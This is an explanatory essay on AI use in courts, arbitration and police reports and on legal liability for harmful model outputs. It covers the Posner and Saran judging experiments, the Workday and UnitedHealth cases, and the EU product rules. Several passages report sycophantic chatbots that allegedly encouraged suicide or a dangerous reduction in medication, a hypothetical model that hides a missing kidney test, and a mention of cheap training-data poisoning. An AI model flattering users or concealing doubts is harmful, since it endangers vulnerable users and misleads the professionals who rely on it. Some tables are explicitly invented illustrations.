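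The court found no violation of due process, because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors, but it restricted the future use of such scores. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices cited concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race and noted that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court on both of his objections, which SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* summarises, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

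### When the tool writes prose

COMPAS, which was not trained on annotators' preferences, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, so researchers can compare its scores with what defendants later did. If 60 of 100 defendants with the same score are arrested again within two years, that is evidence about what the score means. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, but they still allow an outside check on the scores.

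Suppose a language model summarises a defendant's file and writes that he "minimised his role in the offence". No later event will show whether that was the right summary. If the developer tuned the model on preference labels, that phrase resembles wording that annotators liked, perhaps because it was clear, confident or stern.

Model-written summaries also weaken the safeguard that decided *Loomis*, which was that the judge had factors independent of the risk score to support the sentence. A judge can set a score aside and look at the rest of the file, but if a model has summarised that file, its choices affect the supposedly independent factors too. The judge may then copy the summary's wording into the court's reasons, which makes the influence hard to see. A court that wants the safeguard to work with a drafted summary should therefore make sure the judge also reads the original documents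 on any disputed point.

### A war-crimes appeal with four versions

Some researchers have given models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The judges, students and model all received an appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether convicting him of aiding its crimes required proof that he had specifically directed his help towards them.

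The original experimenters had varied two facts. The commander either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. This was meant to be legally irrelevant. The earlier decision supplied as precedent either required specific direction, which supported reversing the conviction, or did not, which supported upholding it. Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times. Differences reported in the 2026 journal version give these rates:

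| Version of the appeal | Convictions upheld by GPT-4o | By judges | By students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports upholding | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges responded strongly to the defendant's character and not measurably to precedent. GPT-4o and the students did the opposite. Posner and Saran call this style formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and disregards everything else, and they consider GPT-4o a competent judge. But that description overstates how closely GPT-4o followed the rules, since it upheld about three convictions in four even when precedent supported reversal (second row). Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

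The comparison has other limits. The 31 judges were spread across four versions of the case, so each version had only about eight. They had an hour, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o to read in full, so it worked from its own summaries, which may have left out some of the details intended to create sympathy.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it apparently affected their decisions. So judges, like models in tests, can give reasons that don't faithfully explain their decisions.

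Instructions did not make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, it still showed no sympathy effect, and it stopped responding to precedent. When they asked for a "legal realist" approach, which allows for moral and practical consequences, it used them to justify the same result. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely but also became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of the judges' tendency. A court that asks a model to "evaluate" a ruling may therefore get a different answer from one that asks it to "decide" the appeal.

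### The follow-up on a car accident

Most judges rarely handle war-crimes appeals, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to an ordinary car accident. The injured passenger's pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, while Kansas law, as the materials presented it, capped such damages at $250,000.

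Half the versions placed the court in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule applying the law of the place of the accident. The rest placed it in South Dakota, which has a looser standard favouring the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o 90% and GPT-4.1 50%.

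As Posner and Saran acknowledge, South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections, so judges who departed from the expected answer by choosing the place of the accident may have been using their discretion legitimately. Judges also seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the expected answers required it in 46%. But discretion can't explain every result. In one Wyoming version, with an accident in Kansas and a sympathetic plaintiff, only a third of the judges applied the fixed rule. The others may have misread the facts or thought the rule unjust.

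### Whether feedback training favours rule-following

Human feedback could help to explain why models stick to rules. An annotator comparing two rulings can easily check whether each applies the precedent provided, but needs more experience to recognise a wise departure from it. If annotators preferred the rule-following answer by 60:40, tuning could make the model give that kind of answer almost every time, as happened with the hospital's firm endings.

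Posner and Saran raise a similar possibility, that developers have built in guardrails that favour the rule of law. They also suggest that models learn the "official story" found in textbooks and published opinions, that judges apply the law and never make it. The base model could learn this story before annotators compared any answers, so this explanation does not depend on their feedback.

Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, because both tested only finished models. The journal version of *Judge AI* states that its main conclusion would not apply to models subject to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that there is no evidence about how such models decide cases. This caveat is puzzling because GPT-4o had already been trained this way, so the experiment itself provides such evidence. The caveat makes more sense if it refers to models tuned specifically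 on judicial work.

The differences between models suggest that feedback is not the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 is also a tuned assistant, yet it matched the expected law in only half of the car-accident runs. The two perfect scores came from newer reasoning models, which may be better at keeping track of where everyone lived and where the accident happened. Automatic checks during training could also have rewarded them for applying stated rules correctly.

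A developer could test the feedback explanation by giving the appeal to versions of the model saved at each stage of training and checking whether precedent began to matter much more only after preference training. The developer could then tune two copies of one starting model, one on labels that favour applying rules strictly and the other on labels that favour fair outcomes. If the copies decided the appeal differently, that would show that feedback can produce the behaviour.

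### The AI arbitrator and its record

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US nonprofit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a system trained on past construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,500 awards and that construction lawyers and arbitrators gave continuous feedback during development. Both parties must opt in, and according to the National Law Review, each claim is limited to $25,000.

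The process leaves a detailed record, but the parties see only part of it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check the system's summaries of their claims and evidence and can correct them. The system then analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator can give it feedback on that analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties don't see the issue analyses or the draft award.

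The AAA does not specify in its public description whether it uses the arbitrator's feedback only to improve the draft in the current case or also to train the system. Feedback used only to improve the draft is part of that case's reasoning, but if the AAA also trains the system on it, the arbitrator becomes an annotator whose views could affect later disputes between other parties. Parties should therefore ask how the AAA uses the feedback before they opt in.

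The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the AI's role differently in different documents. Its website presents the system as an analytical tool that does not decide cases by itself, but its rules require the parties to consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The two accounts are compatible if the human review is genuine. Comparing draft awards with final ones would help to show whether it is, although an arbitrator who changes very little may be deferring to the system or may agree with it. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting errors.

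Real cases have provided little evidence so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's system had not issued an award as of March. The AAA based its estimate of 20% to 25% faster resolution, published the previous October, on early testing. Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) warns that training on past awards could entrench old biases and suppress new legal arguments. Expert feedback might correct some of this, but experts who share the assumptions in the old awards would reinforce them.

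A party that loses an arbitration may struggle to challenge the award. US courts can overturn one only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a man accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the accusation. A Canadian decision did set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors. Saved drafts and a log of the arbitrator's changes would help reveal it.

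### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Tools such as Axon's Draft One turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The report may influence a prosecutor's charge, a plea bargain and a judge's first impression of the case. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes SB 524, the California law on such tools, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025.

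California's SB 524 requires every page of an AI-assisted police report to name the program and carry the notice "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" (LCW, *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the officer must sign the final report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the tool and which footage it processed.

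The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, so the defence can compare it with what the officer signed. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. Officers therefore don't have to answer for AI text they removed as if it were their own, and the defence can't treat every correction as the officer changing their story.

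The law gives the defence a starting point, but no explanation of how the software turned sounds into a narrative. The digital-rights group EFF supports the law but points out that the public still knows little about this step, or about which parts of a report the officer wrote. A defendant who wants to investigate this step needs the transcript, the model version and the instructions given to the model, but none of these is among the two items the audit trail must include.

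### Judges who consult chatbots

When a judge privately asks a chatbot for help, the only record may be a conversation in a personal account. Some judges have disclosed their use of chatbots. In a 2024 insurance case, Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges consider whether language models could help establish the ordinary meaning of words. Because he disclosed what he had asked the models and how they answered, lawyers could criticise both.

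*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpretation. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, participants agreed that judges should not let a model make their decisions. One speaker objected that a model's answers depend on arbitrary design choices, and cited research showing that someone could plant a false fact in training data for as little as $60.

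Guidance to judges mostly relies on their restraint. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and tells them to check its output. California's legislature passed a firmer measure, SB 574, on 1 September 2026. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would require judicial officers to disclose that they relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a legal determination. Captain Compliance, a privacy-compliance company, reports that they would also have to disclose reliance by anyone else involved in that work, which would include a clerk.

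SB 574 would also prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decisions to a generative AI tool. The AAA opposed the bill, whose wording is hard to reconcile with rules that provide for a preliminary decision by AI. NetForLawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026) described the bill as awaiting the governor's signature, so courts and arbitrators would need to check its status before relying on it. In the EU, the AI Act classes many tools for police and judges as high-risk, and the rules for them follow the same postponed timetable as those for credit scoring.

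A party learns little from being told only that a judge "used AI", because the judge could have been checking a citation or asking which side should win. The party needs to know what the judge asked, what the model answered, which version of the model was used, and which part of the ruling drew on the answer.

### Working through a contested report

Suppose a driver is charged with resisting arrest after a traffic stop. The officer's camera recorded an order to get out, the driver asking why, and the officer shouting "stop resisting". The driver then said his arm was caught in the seat belt, but traffic noise covered part of the remark, and the software's transcript marked it as inaudible. The first draft of the police report stated that the driver "refused to exit the vehicle and resisted". Before signing, the officer added that the driver had "pulled away".

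The defence should immediately ask the police and the software company to preserve:

- the original video and audio;
- the software's transcript, including any corrections;
- the first draft, the signed report and a timed log of the edits between them;
- the model version, its settings and its standing instructions;
- any notes or form the officer completed before seeing the draft.

The model version is the most urgent item because the company may replace the model before trial. An expert with access to the same model version can then change one part of the input at a time and generate 30 drafts from each version of the input. The results below are invented.

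| Change to the input | Drafts stating that the driver resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 |
| None, in a second set of runs | 23 of 30 |
| The officer's words "stop resisting" removed | 5 of 30 |
| The remark about the seat belt restored | 9 of 30 |
| The driver's dialect changed to Standard American English | 22 of 30 |
| An instruction to report words and actions without interpreting them | 3 of 30 |

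The second row controls for chance. The third suggests that the model mainly took the claim of resistance from the officer's shout. If so, the report only repeats the officer's account while appearing to confirm it. The fourth shows that the gap in the transcript also mattered. Changing the dialect made no clear difference here, but it was worth testing because Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more likely to convict hypothetical defendants who used African American English.

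Annotators might have contributed to the problem by preferring smooth accounts to ones with acknowledged gaps. The table can't establish this, but the driver's lawyer doesn't need to prove it to show that the model's sentence depended on a missing remark and on the officer's description of events.

Many differences between drafts won't matter to the charge, such as whether the report calls the vehicle a "car". The defence should look for changes that affect the order of events, who made a claim, how certain the claim was, or anything else the prosecution has to prove. If one draft puts the seat-belt remark before the officer used force and another leaves it out, the difference could decide whether the driver is found to have resisted at all.

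The officer added "pulled away", which was not in the first draft. The officer may have felt a movement that the camera missed, or may have remembered the struggle differently after reading that the driver resisted. Notes made before the officer saw the draft would help to distinguish these possibilities, so police forces have a good reason to require them. Generating more drafts would not help, because they show how the software behaves, and only the footage and the witnesses can show what happened at the roadside.

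### One consistent decision-maker for every case

The experiments with judges support using models in court. Two people with the same facts and the same law should not get different results because one judge felt sorry for a party. In the car-accident experiment, the judges gave the expected answer barely more than half the time, while GPT-5 always did. A model also doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. A court can test it in advance, as a bank can test a lending model.

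But models are not always consistent. When Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment with the same settings, GPT-4o gave a different result in 24 of 100 runs. Even a consistent model can be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer in every South Dakota run and the wrong answer in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always preferred the law of the state where both people lived. A group of human judges would be unlikely to make the same mistake in every case.

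A deeper objection is that one set of undisclosed preferences would govern everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 judges would excuse a late filing caused by a family illness, and 40 would not. Of 1,000 such late filers, about 600 would be excused, and the rest could fairly complain that they had drawn the wrong judge. A single model could excuse all 1,000 or none of them. Excusing none would end the unfairness between litigants, but it would also remove the disagreement among judges that might lead an appeal court to examine the question. The annotators or engineers whose choices determined the result would probably never know that they had done so.

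Coan and Surden (2025) warn that legal analysis from a model can seem neutral while having features that its users easily overlook. Posner and Saran object on political grounds that judges differ in experience and moral outlook, and that voters can influence who becomes a judge but have no comparable influence over a model.

Defenders of models can reply that judges have undisclosed preferences too, as the missing references to sympathy showed, and that a model's preferences are easier to test. This is a strong reply to the charge of secrecy if courts publish the tests and let parties run their own. It doesn't answer the objection to uniformity, because even a fully disclosed preference would still apply to every case.

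Posner and Saran suggest letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. Wyoming's rule is about as mechanical as a legal rule can be, but GPT-4.1 still got it wrong every time, so the reviewing judge would have to work out the answer independently to catch the error.

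## Deciding who answers for a harmful decision

A driver who finds a mistake in an AI-drafted police report can challenge it in the same case. Someone who has already been injured or lost a job because of a model's output first has to decide whom to sue. Several parties may have shaped that output, and perhaps none of them controlled it alone.

### What each party knew and could change

| Party | What they usually knew | What they could change | What a court could obtain from them |
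|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The answers and the instructions, but not where anyone would use the model | Their own choices | Testimony about the work |
| Data vendor | Who did the work, how fast and for what pay | Recruitment, training and checks | Schedules, screening tests and the instructions it passed on |
| Developer | The labels, the training settings and its own test results | The instructions, the reward model and the decision to release | Labels, saved versions and tests, unless secrecy or legal privilege protects them |
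| Deployer | Its own patients or customers, its prompt and past errors | The prompt, the permitted uses and the time staff have for checking | Prompts, logs, complaints and review policies |
| Professional who signs | The case in front of them | Whether to accept the output | Notes, and testimony about what they checked |

Holding annotators responsible rarely makes sense. If they followed a bad instruction, the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote it. They can be valuable witnesses, though, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't normally excuse them from answering a court's questions.

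A vendor has more to answer for if it promised pharmacists to the developer but recruited students. The developer knows the most about the training, but the deployer knows things the developer can't, such as how often the deployer's records have gaps. The professional who signs off on the decision has the last chance to stop a mistake, so they are easy to blame, even if they had two minutes to review the file and no way to see how the model reached its advice.

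Responsibility can also be unclear within a developer. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, companies must assign four roles in managing severe, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how they should do this. Regulators can use these assignments to decide whom to question, but they don't give an injured patient a legal claim.

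### How responsibility disappears between them

After an error, the annotators can say they followed instructions, the developer can say it never saw the hospital's records, the hospital can say it never saw the labels, and the doctor can say the hospital chose the software. All of them may be telling the truth. Sometimes nobody was careless enough to be legally liable. In other cases somebody was, but the victim can't prove it because the evidence is split among several companies.

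In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its software. Workday wasn't the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. In March 2026 the court let claims of disparate impact proceed, according to *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026). In June it also let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

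The plaintiffs have had less success in getting the data. Workday had tested one of its tools for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that legal privilege protected the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that the judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for that data, and the judge encouraged the parties to resolve the issue together. She did order Workday to give the plaintiffs its reports to the government on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

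On 10 November Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. To be part of it, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that most of them have no evidence of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the court will hear both of the company's arguments against group claims on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

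Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because even if the software cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, most applications would fail either way, and people who join such a case have usually had many rejections. A better test would compare the success rates of similar applicants of different ages, with and without the features, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

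Workday's better argument is that each employer decides which features to use and how to configure them, so one finding about the software might not apply across thousands of vacancies. But plaintiffs who had to sue one employer at a time would struggle to detect a small bias that becomes clear only across many employers.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Legal route | What the claimant must usually prove | Most useful evidence about the model |
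|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Warnings, complaints and test results that the defendant had seen |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | A comparison with a safer version |
| Discrimination | Someone treated people differently because of a protected trait, or a practice had a disproportionate effect without sufficient justification | Matched files and results by group |
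| Breach of a documentation duty | The duty applied and the defendant failed to meet it; for compensation, also that the law allows private claims and that the failure caused harm | The missing or inaccurate record |

Negligence depends on what the defendant should have foreseen. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The same defence would be weaker for a medical model if it had repeatedly given the same dangerous advice in the developer's own tests.

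Under product liability, claimants usually don't have to prove carelessness, although US rules differ between states. In California, where several of the suits against OpenAI are pending, claimants can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweighed its risks. For a tuned model, the claimant could point to a differently tuned version that did the same job with less flattery.

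A discrimination claim requires comparisons that a single applicant seldom has, though the claimant doesn't have to find the training data that caused the bias. By contrast, a breach of a documentation duty may be easy to prove but hard to connect to the injury. In the hospital example, the blank form didn't cause the patient's bleeding. Such a breach is often more useful as support for another claim.

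### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The revised directive covers software, including AI systems and services that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If a developer supplied a hospital's model in November 2026, the 1985 rules would generally apply, although a later substantial modification could bring the model under the new ones.

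Governments do not all adopt such laws on time, so a claimant should check the law in their own country. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national measures each government has reported. If a country is late, people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but they may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The most important changes for an injured patient concern evidence. The patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but a court can help in several ways:

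- If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
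- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient can win a presumption of a defect, a causal link or both by showing that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions also don't give the patient an automatic right to preference labels. A patient would have to explain why the labels were relevant, perhaps by showing that the model regularly conceals missing test results and that the version before preference training does not. For now, the presumption about safety rules will seldom rest on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, a category that can include medical devices.

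The directive also leaves out many harms that matter in lending and hiring. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. An applicant who is denied a loan or a job because of bias therefore has to claim under another law.

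Medical advice raises a harder question, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing an incorrect health tip was not a defective product, even though a reader was hurt by following the tip. A developer could argue that a model's bad advice is also information. An injured patient could reply that the defect is in the software, which produces such advice repeatedly, whereas the newspaper printed one columnist's mistake. The patient's argument seems stronger, especially for software that a company sells to support clinical decisions, but the courts will have to settle the question.

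A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gap this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules. One Green MEP said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for physical injury, which the new product rules already cover, but less well for a refused loan, where the borrower has no damaged object to show the court.

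### Lawsuits that treat agreeable behaviour as a defect

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to validate users and foster dependence, and their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that its responses had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

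OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is weaker evidence for such a claim than it looks, because the update began on 24 April 2025, after Raine had died, and can't have affected his conversations. The family would need evidence about the versions he used. OpenAI has admitted that none of the evaluations required for the update's release measured sycophancy, which could still help the family if the same was true of those earlier versions.

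More suits have followed. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings cases against technology companies, filed three against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports an allegation that ChatGPT's mixture of medical and spiritual guidance led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine keeping her alive.

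These are allegations, and proving them takes more than showing that the chatbot was agreeable. A court has to decide whether the software is a product, whether the behaviour was a defect, and whether it caused this person's injury. On the first question, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, could proceed, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas and expressions in it. That distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy, because a tendency to flatter is part of the chatbot's design but appears only in its words.

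Causation may be even harder to prove. An expert could replay the conversation on the version of the model the patient used and on one tuned to be less sycophantic. If the first encouraged stopping a medicine in 40 of 100 runs and the second in 2, the tuning would be a likely cause of the advice. But the experiment couldn't show whether the patient would have stopped the medicine anyway.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

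The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). After Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

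The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as one. If 10,000 patients received denials at those rates, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were mistakes. Staff targets are more informative, and Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal documents from 2023 that required staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast or face possible discipline. With a target like that, it's hard to see the reviewer's signature as an independent decision.

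UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because the plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) therefore required the company to produce records of the tool's purpose and expected benefits, the names of its developers, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. But the company did not have to hand over the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge did not consider them relevant to the contract claims.

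Neither the UnitedHealth order nor the one in *Mobley* required a company to disclose human feedback used to train a model, and neither dispute was about preference labels. The UnitedHealth order suggests that access will depend heavily on the claim. A claimant who argues that the company promised a doctor's decision may not need the training data, while one who argues that the tuning itself was defective has a much better reason to ask for it. The size of the data and privacy concerns need not prevent disclosure. In a copyright case, a New York court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, although these were users' chats rather than annotators' judgements.

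The UnitedHealth case is still far from trial. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect alter prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) granted the motion on 1 September, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December for the request to sue as a class and about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, so these dates may have moved.

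### What replaced Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans and health care. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, is narrower and drops that general duty. Its main requirements are to tell people that a system influenced a decision, describe the system's role if the decision was unfavourable, and offer human review.

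Samayoa (2026), in *Colorado is ground zero for AI's 2008 moment*, calls this a retreat and correctly objects that a plain description of an AI system's role does not explain its reasoning. For example, "Software ranked your application, and a manager made the decision" describes the role accurately but gives the applicant no reason for the rejection. That description would still have helped the people in *Mobley*, many of whom can't show that the software ranked them at all. Losing the duty of care matters more, although even the original Act would not have let rejected applicants sue under it, because it left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

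### What better records would have revealed

A court can compare a model's output with the developer's published behaviour rules. OpenAI's public Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy by February 2025. In *Raine*, the family's lawyers could compare that rule with the transcripts and ask why the model had departed from it. The rule can't explain the departure or show whether OpenAI knew of it, and if courts punish every departure, developers may publish vaguer rules.

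An independent audit would be more useful in *Mobley*, because the plaintiffs could read results that Workday's lawyers now keep private. But an audit covers only what is in its scope. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent check for race and sex bias but not age bias, so that check would not have addressed the age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to preserve privilege. There is a case for allowing this, since a company that fears its own results may not test at all. A reasonable compromise would protect a company's exploratory tests and separately require a standard audit that others can see.

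Preserved training records matter most when the claim is about how the model was tuned. In the epilepsy case, the model version, the reward model and the labels on medical questions could show whether the alleged behaviour increased during preference training. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence, but by then it may have retired the version or deleted the labels. Keeping everything indefinitely would be expensive and would expose annotators and users to leaks. Keeping only the instructions, coded labels and released versions for as long as people can bring claims would avoid much of that expense and risk.

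Contracts can require companies to pass information down the chain. Workday's agreement with its customers allows it to produce their data under a court order, but didn't give it the right to demand the data from them. A better clause would require each customer to record which features were on and what score each applicant received, and to supply those records when a claim arises. Those records would settle much of the argument over which applicants the software had scored. However, small hospitals and banks have little power to negotiate such terms, and an injured person usually can't enforce a contract between two companies, so legislators would probably have to make the clause compulsory.

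### A hospital error with two causes

Suppose a patient arrives in hospital taking a blood thinner that the kidneys remove from the body. The patient's record has no recent kidney test. The hospital's model recommends restarting the drug at the usual dose without flagging the missing test. A doctor signs the plan, the drug builds up, and the patient suffers a serious bleed that costs $400,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

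Investigators find two likely causes of the harmful decision. The developer had told annotators to "prefer answers that commit to a recommendation", and the hospital's prompt told the model to "end with one action and do not list doubts". To test both causes, the developer retrains the model without the labels collected under its instruction. The investigators then run the patient's record through the original and retrained models, with and without the hospital's instruction, 1,000 times for each combination. The numbers in this example are invented.

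| | Neutral prompt | Hospital's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model retrained without those labels | 20 dangerous recommendations | 60 |
| Model as sold | 50 | 300 |

Together, the instruction and the hospital's prompt raised the number of errors from 20 to 300, although the instruction alone would have added only 30 and the prompt alone only 40. The developer can truthfully say that its model rarely made the mistake until the hospital changed the prompt, but the hospital can also truthfully say that its prompt would have done little harm with a better model.

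A civil court typically asks whether the harm would probably have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. If every run that fails under the safer arrangement would also fail under the riskier one, a neutral prompt would have prevented 250 of the 300 errors (83%), and removing the labels would have prevented 240 (80%). Both parties are therefore probable causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most of the errors required both the original prompt and the labels.

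The causal shares add up if we introduce the two causes in each possible order and average what each one adds. The labels add 30 errors if they come first and 240 if they come second, an average of 135. The prompt adds 40 if it comes first and 250 if it comes second, an average of 145. The labels therefore account for 48% of the 280 extra errors and the prompt for 52%.

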